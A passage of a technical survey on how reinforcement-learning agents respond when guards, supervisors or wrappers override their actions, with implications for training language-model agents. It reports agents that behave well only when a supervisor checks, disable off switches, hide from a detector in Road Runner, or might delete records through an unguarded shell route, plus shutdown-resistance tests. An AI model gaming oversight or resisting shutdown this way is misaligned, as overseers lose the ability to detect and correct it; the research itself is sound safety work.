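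$$51 - 53 = (17 - 53) + (51 - 17) = -36 + 34$$

Across eight model configurations, the extra layer lowered the success rate of commands by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points. The command text was identical in each comparison, so the model cannot have caused the drop. Describing the layer to the model restored 30.4 to 60.7 points for six configurations, but Qwen3.5-27B gained nothing and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite did slightly worse. This may explain why a similar description of the path did not help the older, smaller models on IEC-Bench, where one of them fell from 50 passed pairs to 36.

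Li and colleagues built their tasks to cause quoting problems and do not estimate how common such layers are. They also change only one stage. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* applied the QuoteBench replay to its own benchmark. The replay detected all 20 failures at the host wrapper but none of the 48 at the process interface, because its reference route, a temporary file, still passed through that interface. The replay's advantage is that it measures compensation, which a search for the first divergence does not.

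Correct escaping at the extra layer removed all the damage in all 448 replays of commands from models that had not been told about that layer. But a model that has adapted to a faulty wrapper may do worse once someone fixes it. GPT-5.6-sol passed only 31 tasks when its adapted commands ran directly, so an engineer who repairs a wrapper should also correct the description of it that the model receives with the tool.

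## How learning algorithms respond when their actions are changed

GPT-5.6-sol compensated for a faulty wrapper because its prompt described the fault. Training can teach a model to compensate similarly without such a description, since the model's rewards depend on what the wrapper does with its actions. Some learning algorithms learn a policy that accounts for the wrapper's changes, while others learn the policy they would have learned if nothing had changed their actions.

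*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and a person then has to shut it down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward for those trips. The average reward for a trip is therefore 0.5, less than for sorting, and the robot may learn to stay indoors even though nobody intended the shutdowns to teach it which job matters more.

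Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if its policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They compared two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep a table of numbers $Q(s,a)$, each an estimate of the total reward that follows from executing action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, the algorithm moves the entry for the executed action towards a target. If the step earned reward $r$ and led to state $s'$, the targets are:

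$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Sarsa uses the action that comes next, so if an operator forces a bad action, its low value also lowers the values of the states that lead there. Q-learning uses the best entry for the new state, whatever the operator does. In one example, with $\gamma = 0.5$, moving to a place where interruptions happen is worth 2 if none occur, but less than 1.75 if the operator interrupts at least half the time. Staying away is worth 1.8. With interruptions that frequent, Q-learning still learns to go there, while Sarsa learns to stay away. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not, and that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if the next action in its target is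 drawn from the learner's own policy instead of being the one the operator forced.

An algorithm's objective, the condition that its policy satisfies once training has finished, predicts how it responds when its actions are changed. Leike and colleagues saw Q-learning and Sarsa respond differently in experiments. They suggested that this was because Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning it can learn about one policy while following another, and Sarsa is "on-policy". Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this distinction doesn't explain the difference. They tested three on-policy algorithms. One ended with the same policy as Q-learning, while the other two differed from Q-learning and from each other.

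### The modified-action Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward $R(s,a)$, a discount factor and the probabilities $P_S(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving from one state to another. In this process, the environment executes whatever action the policy $\pi$ produces. Langlois and Everitt drop that assumption by adding one function,

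$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s),$$

the probability that the environment receives action $a$ in state $s$ when the learner's policy is $\pi$. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. The learner specifies $\pi$, the virtual policy. The environment receives actions from the empirical policy, $\dot\pi(a \mid s) = P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$. Proposed actions therefore come from the virtual policy and executed actions from the empirical one. If nothing changes the actions, the two are equal.

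Suppose the model in the customer-records example proposes deletion with probability 0.7, archiving with probability 0.2 and asking the user with probability 0.1. If the wrapper archives whenever the model proposes deletion, as in case (d), the empirical probabilities are 0, 0.9 and 0.1. If the wrapper masks deletion and rescales the other two probabilities, they are 0, 0.67 and 0.33. In both cases the virtual policy is still 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

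$P_A$ depends on the whole policy, not just on one proposed action, so it can describe a supervisor who inspects a network's internal activity or tests the policy in a simulation before letting it act. It can also describe a robot with a broken motor.

### Three objectives that come apart

In an ordinary decision process, the following objectives all lead to an optimal policy. Once something changes the actions, they no longer agree.

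Reward maximization selects the policy with the highest total reward in practice:

$$\pi^{\mathrm{RM}} = \arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R_t \;\Big|\; \pi\Big]$$

Evolution strategies pursue this objective by trying many variants of a policy and favouring those that score well, without evaluating individual steps. The score comes from executed actions, so it includes the effect of every change. Langlois and Everitt prove that a policy satisfies this objective if and only if it is optimal for the modified process.

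Bellman optimality, which Q-learning pursues, requires a table that satisfies

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_S(s,a)} \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

and a policy that takes the action with the highest entry. $P_A$ does not appear in the equation, so its solutions are exactly the optimal table and policy for the process without modifications. An override changes which entry the algorithm updates at a given step, but not the value towards which that entry moves.

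Q-learning reaches this solution only if training executes every action in every state infinitely often. A wrapper can prevent this. In case (d), deletion never executes, so its entry keeps its arbitrary starting value and the theorem does not determine which policy results. Learners usually explore by occasionally taking a random action, but Langlois and Everitt point out that this does not guarantee that every action is executed, because the wrapper can change the random actions too. Orseau and Armstrong meet the condition by never interrupting with certainty, although the probability of interruption may approach 1 as training continues. The proof that Q-learning ignores overrides therefore applies to a guard only if it occasionally lets the action through.

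Sarsa's objective is a table that correctly values the learner's current policy, together with a policy that takes the action with the highest entry. It can be extended to the modified process in two ways, because the next action $a'$ can come from either policy. If $a'$ comes from the virtual policy, the solution is again the optimal policy for the unmodified process. The corresponding algorithm, Virtual Sarsa, converges to it if training visits every state-action pair infinitely often and random exploration fades away. If $a'$ comes from the empirical policy, the equation becomes

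$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_S(s,a)}\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim P_A(\cdot \mid \pi, s')}\, Q(s',a')$$

Langlois and Everitt prove that, for any fixed policy, this table equals the ordinary value table of the empirical policy, $Q_{\dot\pi}$. Each entry therefore gives the correct value of executing $a$ now if the wrapper keeps making changes later. But the learner then picks the highest entry as if that action were certain to execute, so the resulting policy accounts for changes to later actions but not to the present one.

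This last objective can also have no solution. In a one-state example with $\gamma = 0.9$, action 1 is worth 2, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 earns 1 and lets the learner choose again. The wrapper replaces action 3 with action 2, but only if the policy picks action 3 with certainty. As long as the policy might pick another action, action 3 is worth more than 2, so the learner should always pick it. Once it always does, action 3 is worth −0.8 and action 1 is better. If a solution exists, Empirical Sarsa converges to it under the same conditions as Virtual Sarsa.

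Langlois and Everitt describe two incentives that a learning objective can create. A learner has an adversarial state incentive if it prefers to reach states where overrides constrain it less. It has an adversarial policy incentive if it prefers a policy that avoids triggering an override at the current step. Reward maximization allows both, the empirical version of Sarsa's objective allows only the state incentive, and the objectives of Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa allow neither.

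### Four algorithms on three tasks

Langlois and Everitt built a task with three states to separate the objectives. The learner first chooses whether to do a job in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. It can then complete the job as intended or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the job gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw gives 1 and 3. Whenever the learner is in the real state, a supervisor runs the learner's policy in the simulated one. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor replaces the learner's real action with "abort", which gives a reward of -3.

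They also adapted two grid tasks by Leike and colleagues. In the off-switch task, a supervisor may stop the learner on its way to a goal unless the learner first presses a button that disables the switch. In the whisky task, a bottle stands on the way to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but random actions then replace 90% of the learner's own and mostly lead away from the goal.

| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables off switch? | Drinks whisky? |
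|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 | Yes | No |

The average rewards are for the three-state task and follow from its rules. For comparison, choosing reality and completing the job in both states would earn an average of 1.8. Each algorithm learned the policy shown in the table in all 100 of its training runs on this task. The grid tasks had fewer runs (the paper gives both 10 and 15). Virtual Sarsa sometimes switched between strategies while learning the off-switch task.

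Q-learning's table is correct for a world without the supervisor, even though its result looks like a failure to learn. In that world, choosing reality is worth $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 1 = 2.8$, but under supervision it earns −2.6. Q-learning can learn that exploiting in reality gives a reward of 3 because its random exploration makes the simulated policy behave differently about one time in 15, and the supervisor then lets the real action through. If the supervisor had always aborted, Q-learning could not have learned this.

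Empirical Sarsa also exploits the flaw in both states, but the aborts lower the value it assigns to the real state, so it chooses the simulation. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which completes the job in simulation, where the supervisor is checking, and exploits the flaw in the real state. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. The policy from evolution strategies would pass a test in simulation and show the flaw only in its real actions.

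### Interruption and damage

No algorithm behaves as a designer would want in both of the table's last two columns. The algorithms that leave the off switch alone drink the whisky, and those that avoid the whisky disable the switch. Both the supervisor and the whisky act through $P_A$, so an algorithm that ignores one also ignores the other. A robot trained with Q-learning might accept interruptions from its operator and also fail to protect its own motors.

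Langlois and Everitt propose that the designer decide, for each kind of change, whether the algorithm observes the action before or after it. Suppose the wrapper turns a proposal $y$ into an executed action $a$ with probability $K(a \mid y, s)$. If the training data contain $y$, the change becomes part of how the environment responds:

$$P'(s' \mid s, y) = \sum_a K(a \mid y, s)\, P_S(s' \mid s, a)$$

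When Q-learning is trained on the action it proposed, it treats the change like any other consequence of its choice. A designer could therefore give it the proposed actions after the whisky and the executed actions during an interruption, and it would avoid the whisky and leave the switch alone. The designer would need a record of both actions and of what made them differ. The override would also have to depend only on the policy's behaviour in the current state. The supervisor in the three-state task acts on what the policy would do in a different state, so recording the proposed action cannot make that override an ordinary consequence of the agent's choice.

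Recent work differs on whether algorithms should learn from the executed action or the proposed one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic, the part of a learner that estimates values, on the executed action. *BALLAST* (2026), a defence system for industrial plants, stores the proposed action with a penalty.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) analyse a related choice for robots and other systems with continuous actions. Their safeguard replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. A designer can treat the safeguard as part of the environment, so that the critic has to learn its effects, or build it into the policy and compute the training update through it. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable values are the same in both designs. Unlike Q-learning, neither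 design makes the agent indifferent to overrides, because both train it to maximise reward with the safeguard in place.

The designs do differ in how easily an agent learns. If a safeguard limits speed to 10, proposals of 12 and 50 both become 10 and earn the same reward, so the agent cannot learn from the reward that 12 was closer to being safe. With the safeguard inside the policy, the update can lose all information about how to change the proposed speed. In experiments by Markgraf and colleagues, this did more harm than the corresponding problem when the safeguard was in the environment, but corrections to the training method could close the gap.

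### The override in a causal diagram

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. They redraw the modified-action process as a causal diagram in which the decision $D_t$ affects the state only through a second variable $X_t$, the action that takes effect:

$$D_t \rightarrow X_t \rightarrow S_t$$

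Each variable also has a mechanism, the rule that determines it. The mechanism is the wrapper's rule for $X_t$ and the policy for $D_t$. An arrow from the wrapper's rule to the policy means that changing the rule would make training produce a different policy. A developer can look for this arrow by training twice, with different rules, and comparing the policies.

Kenton and colleagues include the arrow because they assume the learner maximizes its reward. Under the conditions of the Q-learning theorem, the same experiment would produce no arrow. Their diagram also removes an ambiguity in Langlois and Everitt's, where an arrow from the override into the policy could suggest that the learner observes the override before deciding. The newer diagram shows the decision depending only on the state, and shows the override's influence on training separately.

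In the same paper, Kenton and colleagues question whether incentives can be read from such diagrams at all, and they name the work of Langlois and Everitt among the applications in doubt. They conclude that the method is reliable only when nothing in the diagram influences any mechanism other than the policy. A guard that developers rewrite after watching what the model does would break that condition. The doubt applies to the two adversarial incentives, which are defined using the diagrams. It does not affect the results about which policy solves each objective, because those come from the equations.

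### From tables to language models

These theorems describe a table that training fills in completely. A language model has no such table, and training cannot try every action in every state because most contexts never occur twice. Developers also mostly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of outputs that scored well. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search for a policy directly can easily be made safely interruptible.

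Langlois and Everitt ran one experiment with REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method. Each algorithm chose among three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the wrapper tended to select whichever actions the policy made unlikely. Evolution strategies learned to give the best action a probability of only 0.02 and received an average reward of 0.55. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best action and received −0.46. REINFORCE behaved unlike any of the others, splitting its choices almost evenly between the best and the middle action and receiving −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left an explanation to future work.

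A common arrangement is easier to analyse. Suppose the wrapper responds only to the proposal $y$, the training program credits the reward to $y$, and $\bar r(y)$ is the average reward after the wrapper has dealt with it. In a one-step task, the average REINFORCE update is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\bar r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\big] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\bar r(y)\big]$$

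The right-hand side is the direction in which reward rises fastest with the wrapper in place. A language model that learns this way should therefore adapt to its wrapper as a reward maximizer does, although training may stop well short of the best policy. The equation does not apply to the three-action experiment, where the wrapper responded to the policy's probabilities instead of to a single proposal.

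An experiment in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) fits this prediction. Schulz used REINFORCE to train pairs of copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on a game in which the model answers A or B twice. The model had already learned to answer "B, then A". One copy in each pair was likely to receive a reward when it gave that answer. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order whatever it answered, as if a wrapper had replaced its answers with the first copy's. Both copies received a small penalty for starting with B.

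Over eight pairs, the copies that controlled their rewards answered "B, then A" in 4,039 of 4,096 games, and their twins did so in 634. The twins moved towards "A, then A", which they gave in 2,369 games. They had learned to avoid the cost, the one consequence that still depended on their answers. When Schulz then trained every copy on a new task, those that had controlled their rewards improved by 4.02 percentage points more than their twins. Copies that had received no rewards learned about as fast as the twins, so the difference arose mostly because control helped the copies that had it. A wrapper that overrides most of a model's proposals during training might deny it that benefit, though a game with two letters is weak evidence for this.

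In the tabular results, the current state contains everything relevant, but some learners see only part of their surroundings and have to remember the rest. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) extend the modified-action process to these learners in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*. They simulated a drone whose policy kept a running memory of nearby traffic while a supervisor sometimes took over the steering. After the policy regained control, its memory contained less usable information about the task and the drone was more likely to collide, even though the policy's observations had included the supervisor's turns. The best of three designs that also feed information about interruptions into the memory reduced these collisions by 74%.

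The drone's policy was not learning during these flights. When it regained control, it had to continue from wherever the supervisor had steered the aircraft, and with an altered memory. The findings suggest that the altered memory prolongs the drone's poor performance, because it changes the next turns, which change the flight path and therefore what enters the memory afterwards. A language model's context can change similarly when a wrapper edits a call. For example, a model might copy the 2019 date into its next task. Conrad and colleagues did not test language models, but their result shows that an algorithm that learns to ignore interruptions may still produce a policy that performs badly after one.

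Developers can also change the reward instead of the action that the algorithm observes. In 2026, *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported training two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to pursue their goals well for any given length of run while choosing at random between shorter and longer runs. The models were then tested in a new setting where they could pay to influence when shutdown happened. According to a summary of the work, training cut the average probability that they did so by about half. Llama's dropped from 0.42 to 0.23, and Qwen's from 0.62 to 0.30. This result does not show how either model would respond to a wrapper that changed its actions during training.

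Tests of finished models leave that question open too. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into recorded tasks and gave seven current models a way to verify who had sent them. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of coding tasks and 3.6% on another, where Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7%. The models could refuse these requests, which they could not do with an override. Their training also differed in many ways, so the results cannot show whether a learning algorithm caused the refusals. To find out, someone would have to train copies of one model with the same rewards and overrides and vary only the learning rule, as Langlois and Everitt did with their small tasks.

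## Choosing which action and reward to train on

A reinforcement learning program stores each training step as a tuple, a list of the state, an action, the reward and the next state. If a guard changed the action, the program can store either the proposed action or the executed one. The developer can also lower the reward when the guard intervenes. These choices affect whether the model learns to make acceptable proposals or keeps relying on the guard to correct unacceptable ones.

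*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes four options. In the table, the model proposes $y$ in state $s$, the guard executes $a$, and the environment returns reward $r$ and next state $s'$. The penalty $c$ applies only if the guard changes the action.

| What the program credits | Tuple | Learning it suits |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal | $(s, y, r, s')$ | On-policy |
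| The proposal, with a penalty | $(s, y, r-c, s')$ | On-policy |
| The executed action | $(s, a, r, s')$ | Off-policy |
| Both, if the guard intervened | $(s, y, r-c, s')$ and $(s, a, r, s')$ | Off-policy |

On-policy algorithms assume that the current policy produced the actions in the training data, which is true of its proposals but not of actions that the guard chose. Off-policy algorithms can learn from either. Krasowski and colleagues cite a finding by Gros and colleagues that Q-learning needs no adjustment when it assigns the reward to the proposed action. The guard's changes then count as part of the environment.

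An entry that pairs "delete" with a reward of 1 therefore correctly describes what followed the proposal, even if the guard archived the records instead. It is misleading only if someone reads it as evidence about deletion or runs the model without the guard.

### How guards distort exploration

A guard also affects which actions the learner gets to try. In an earlier example, a model proposed deletion with probability 0.7, archiving with 0.2 and asking the user with 0.1. If the guard forbids deletion, the executed actions depend on how it does so:

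| Guard's response to deletion | Archive | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| Always archives instead | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Picks a permitted action at random | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Masks deletion beforehand | 0.67 | 0.33 |

A fixed replacement fills the data with one action. A random replacement spreads the trials more evenly across actions, which encourages exploration but uses less of what the policy has already learned. Masking keeps the policy's two-to-one preference for archiving over asking.

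Projection, which replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one, concentrates trials at the edge of what the guard permits. If a policy proposes speeds spread evenly between 0 and 20 and the limit is 10, half of all trials run at exactly 10. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, projecting to the edge often left few safe actions for the next step, and several unsafe proposals in a row quickly reduced that number further.

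Pranger and Könighofer (2026) point out in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that masking needs a learning algorithm that accepts a mask. Their software calculates the risk of each action and masks those above a limit. If every action exceeds the limit, it leaves the least risky ones available, so a log can contain a dangerous action that the model chose and the mask allowed. For a guard that replaces actions, the software lets the developer choose the substitute, which affects the data the learner receives. The substitute might be a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action, or the permitted action with the highest estimated value.

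### One update, worked out

Suppose a policy proposes deletion with probability 0.6 and archiving with probability 0.4. The guard turns every deletion into archiving, and archiving earns 1. The policy is a softmax, which means that it has a score, or logit, for each action and computes

$$\pi(\text{archive}) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_D}}$$

The REINFORCE method multiplies the reward by the gradient of the log-probability of the credited action. For the archive logit $z_A$, those gradients are

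$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(\text{archive})}{\partial z_A} = 1-0.4 = 0.6 \qquad \frac{\partial \log \pi(\text{delete})}{\partial z_A} = -0.4$$

A positive average update makes archiving more likely. If the program credits the proposal, the average is

$$0.6 \times 1 \times (-0.4) + 0.4 \times 1 \times 0.6 = 0$$

Training aims to maximize the reward with the guard in place, which is 1 whatever the policy proposes. Each rewarded proposal to delete makes deletion more likely, and each rewarded proposal to archive makes it less likely. These effects cancel on average, so the policy doesn't change, though chance may move it either way in a real run. If the developer then removes the guard, the model deletes records 60% of the time.

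With a penalty of 0.5 for each intervention, a proposal to delete earns only 0.5:

$$0.6 \times 0.5 \times (-0.4) + 0.4 \times 1 \times 0.6 = 0.12$$

The objective is now $1 - 0.5\,\pi(\text{delete})$, which is highest when the policy never proposes deletion. With enough training, the model would archive even without the guard. Any positive penalty would have this effect in this one-step case, since the model can avoid it by proposing the action the guard would have executed anyway.

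If the program credits the executed action without any correction, it credits archiving every time:

$$1 \times 1 \times 0.6 = 0.6$$

This is the gradient of $\log \pi(\text{archive})$, which a developer would use to train a model to imitate examples of archiving. The model is learning to copy the guard, and the reward only scales the update. If archiving earned −1, the update would be −0.6 and the model would become more likely to choose deletion, an action that never ran.

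Importance weighting is the usual correction for learning from actions that a different policy chose. It multiplies the update by the policy's probability of the action divided by the probability with which the action was actually executed. Here the ratio is $0.4/1$, so the average update is

$$\frac{0.4}{1} \times 1 \times 0.6 = 0.24$$

The intended objective is the average reward without the guard. If an unguarded deletion earns $r_D$, the true gradient of that objective is $0.24\,(1-r_D)$, which equals 0.24 only when $r_D = 0$. The guard blocks every deletion, so the data contain no evidence about $r_D$, and the calculation in effect sets it to zero. If an unguarded deletion would earn 2, the true gradient is −0.24, which has the opposite sign. As with Q-learning, the correction works only if the guard sometimes lets the action run.

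The next table shows what would happen if the developer made one average update of size 1 and then removed the guard. Before the update, the model would delete records 60% of the time.

| What the program credits | Average update | Deletions without the guard |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal | 0 | 60% |
| The proposal, with a penalty of 0.5 | 0.12 | 54% |
| The executed action, uncorrected | 0.6 | 31% |
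| The executed action, with importance weighting | 0.24 | 48% |
| Both the penalized proposal and the executed action | 0.48 | 36% |

The large effect of crediting the executed action can disappear in practice, because most practical algorithms subtract a baseline, often an estimate of the average reward, to make updates less noisy. The executed action always earns 1 here, so a baseline of 1 reduces both the 0.6 and the 0.24 to zero. The penalty's update stays at 0.12 with any constant baseline. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the average update when the credited actions come from the policy itself. Executed actions don't meet this condition when a guard removes every deletion.

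Masking deletion also gives an update of zero, but here because archiving has probability 1, which leaves no choice to reinforce. The two logits don't change, so the model deletes 60% of the time once the developer removes the mask. In a neural network, training on other situations might still change this preference, because all situations share the same weights. A language model's call also consists of many tokens instead of a single choice, which adds complications this example leaves out.

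### The options in a benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared the four options on two simulated tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and steadying a drone against random disturbances. This earlier study used five even older algorithms, with ten random seeds each. Three were off-policy (TD3, SAC and DQN), and two were versions of PPO, which is on-policy.

On the drone task, crediting the proposed action and adding a penalty gave the highest average reward and the fewest interventions, whether the guard replaced actions or projected them. The average reward was also higher than for training without a guard. A constant penalty was enough, and the reported rewards exclude it, so the comparison with the other options is fair.

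Training on the executed action, either alone or together with the penalized proposed action, lowered performance under replacement and raised it under projection. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement usually changes an action more than projection does, so the policy is less likely to have produced the executed action itself.

The algorithms behind these averages differed greatly. After training on the pendulum with projection, the continuous version of PPO still needed the guard on 76% of steps if it was trained on executed actions, but on almost none if it was trained on proposed actions. TD3 needed the guard on almost no steps in either case. This fits the advice to train on executed actions only with off-policy algorithms.

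In later experiments by Markgraf and colleagues, penalties had less consistent effects. The penalty was proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. In the earlier speed-limit example, a proposal of 50 would be penalized 400 times as heavily as one of 12, which gives the learner information that the reward alone lacked. With A2C, an on-policy algorithm, such penalties clearly improved the results on a pendulum and a drone, and slightly improved them on an energy management task. They made the results slightly worse on a navigation task, where the best safe route passed close to obstacles. Large penalties could also make the results on the pendulum considerably worse.

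Krasowski and colleagues left open whether a guard requires a correction to the gradient or a penalty is enough in practice. The worked example suggests the answer depends on the goal. A developer who wants to maximize reward with a guard that will stay in place needs no correction, but one who wants the model to behave well without the guard needs some signal that separates the guard's successes from the model's.

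### Running the policy without its guard

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest theoretical case for keeping the guard. It proves that training behind a guard need not lower the best performance a policy can eventually reach. The result requires a guard that prevents every failure but changes only those actions that could lead to a state where failure may become unavoidable. Training must also start in a safe state, and the same guard must run after training.

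The theorem covers only the executed actions, so a policy can be optimal even if it proposes bad actions, as long as the guard changes them. In the deletion example, every policy is optimal by this standard, including one that always proposes deletion. The theorem also assumes a perfect guard, but an overly strict guard can block the best safe behaviour.

Some recent robotics systems also keep the guard. *FAITH* (2026) trains a policy through its filter with no safety term in the reward, then evaluates the two together. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, and reports that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides because their consequences are part of its training. Training can therefore reduce interventions without a penalty if overrides lower the reward in some other way, such as by slowing a robot down. In the deletion example,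 an override does not reduce the reward, so the agent has no such incentive to avoid it.

A falling intervention rate doesn't show how a policy would behave without its safety filter. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), the filter for a drifting vehicle made fewer corrections as training went on, but the remaining corrections could be the ones that prevented a crash. Finding out requires testing the policy with the filter off.

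In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained policies to steer a simulated point past obstacles to a goal, using a filter that changed each proposed action only as much as needed to satisfy a safety rule. Some policies also received a penalty based on how far the proposed action broke the rule and how much the filter changed it. The table shows how often each policy succeeded in 1,000 random test environments.

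| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |

The two policies trained with the filter were indistinguishable when it was on. When it was off, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than one trained without a filter. Its training included a penalty for collisions, but the filter prevented the collisions that would have taught it to avoid them.

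The penalty accounts for nearly all the difference. Adding the filter to the penalty raised unfiltered success by only 0.8 percentage points, or eight test environments. The gap was larger when Yang and colleagues trained the policies with random disturbances (91.7% compared with 87.6%). The filter helped more clearly during training, when it prevented unsafe actions that a penalty alone would not have stopped.

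Yang and colleagues say the combined method makes a runtime filter unnecessary, and a humanoid robot trained with it avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without one. In the navigation test, however, removing the filter raised failures from 10 to 73 in 1,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure would do. The experiments also involve physical movement with a precise safety rule, so they are weak evidence about an agent that manages customer records.

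### Human intervention and forgotten penalties

In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a human acted as the guard. For about four and a half hours, this person watched an agent learn an Atari game and replaced any action that would have led to a catastrophe. The agent received a penalty for each action the person blocked. The researchers then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over.

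In Pong, the researchers defined moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe. In Space Invaders, it was shooting one's own barriers. The agents learned both games without a single catastrophe, but in Pong the agent never entirely stopped proposing the forbidden move. Its long-run attempt rate depended on whether it was still learning and whether it chose actions at random or always took the most probable one:

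| | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.012 attempts per game | 0.003 |
| Most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

The main cause was forgetting. Once an agent rarely attempts a forbidden action, its recent training data contain few penalties, and further updates can undo what it learned. After the Pong agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing the catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 0.3. A developer who tests one saved version of a policy without its guard may therefore get a good result even though the next version would fail the same test. Agents that were penalized but never blocked also kept causing catastrophes.

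A guard is also harder to train when the agent attempts fewer catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues needed 120 examples of catastrophes in Pong, which took four hours to collect because a new agent attempted them often. They estimate that collecting the same number from an agent that had already learned to avoid them would take 110 days of human labour.

### Avoiding the harm or avoiding the guard

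A penalty for interventions depends on what the guard detects, which may differ from what causes harm. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a penalty could fail altogether if the learner finds an unintended way to earn reward. Saunders and colleagues saw an agent find such a way in Road Runner, the third game they tested.

Losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, but dying at the right moment let the agent repeat part of that level and earn more points than it could on the next. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker failed to detect the danger, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

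The penalty alone did not cause this. Suppose a harmful action earns $h$ if it gets through, the guard catches it with probability $d$, and the safe replacement earns $g$. With penalty $c$, proposing the harmful action pays better than proposing the safe one if

$$(1-d)(h-g) > d\,c$$

Let $h=3$ and $g=1$. Without a penalty, any chance of getting past the guard makes the harmful proposal worthwhile, because a blocked attempt loses no reward. With a penalty of 0.5, the harmful proposal isn't worthwhile if the guard catches 90% of attempts, but it is if the guard catches half. If the guard misses a route entirely, $d=0$ and no penalty is large enough to discourage its use. For example, a penalty on `delete_records` might teach a model to delete the same rows through a shell command that the guard doesn't check, because the penalty makes that route more rewarding by comparison.

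One response is to repair the guard as its failures appear. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's training data and retrained it. The death rate fell by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Without oversight, it was 0.005. Some deaths still occurred, and the repair depended on somebody noticing them and watching the videos.

A guard with a mathematical guarantee does not miss harms as long as its model of the environment is right, but such guards tend to block some safe actions. The ones that Krasowski and colleagues study never approve an unsafe action but may reject a safe one that they cannot verify. A penalty then teaches the policy to avoid some harmless actions too. That may be acceptable for a drone, but it could make an office agent refuse ordinary work.

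A designer can also base the penalty on the size of the violation, as Yang and colleagues did in part. This gives the learner more information than a fixed penalty for each intervention, but it doesn't help with harms that the rule leaves out, because the same rule defines both the filter and the penalty.

Penalties based on human intervention have a similar weakness. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a method called RLIF, which turns the start of an intervention into a negative reward. RLIF doesn't require the person's correction to be close to the best available action, but it depends on when people step in, so a kind of error that a supervisor regularly misses would go unpenalized.

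A developer could test whether a model avoids deleting records or only avoids triggering the guard by running the model on a copy of the database with the guard switched off and counting the missing records. The count should not rely on the guard's rules, and the test should include routes that the guard never covered, such as the shell. A model that learned only to satisfy the guard could have an intervention rate of zero and still delete records.

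## Training a language model through the wrapper it will be used with

A training program needs a record of both the proposed action and the executed one to choose which to credit. In simulations of drones and pendulums, it has both because one program runs the learner, the guard and the environment. Many systems for training language-model agents in 2026 leave the wrapper outside the training program, which then receives only the wrapper's requests to the model and the model's responses.

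### Why the wrapper runs unchanged

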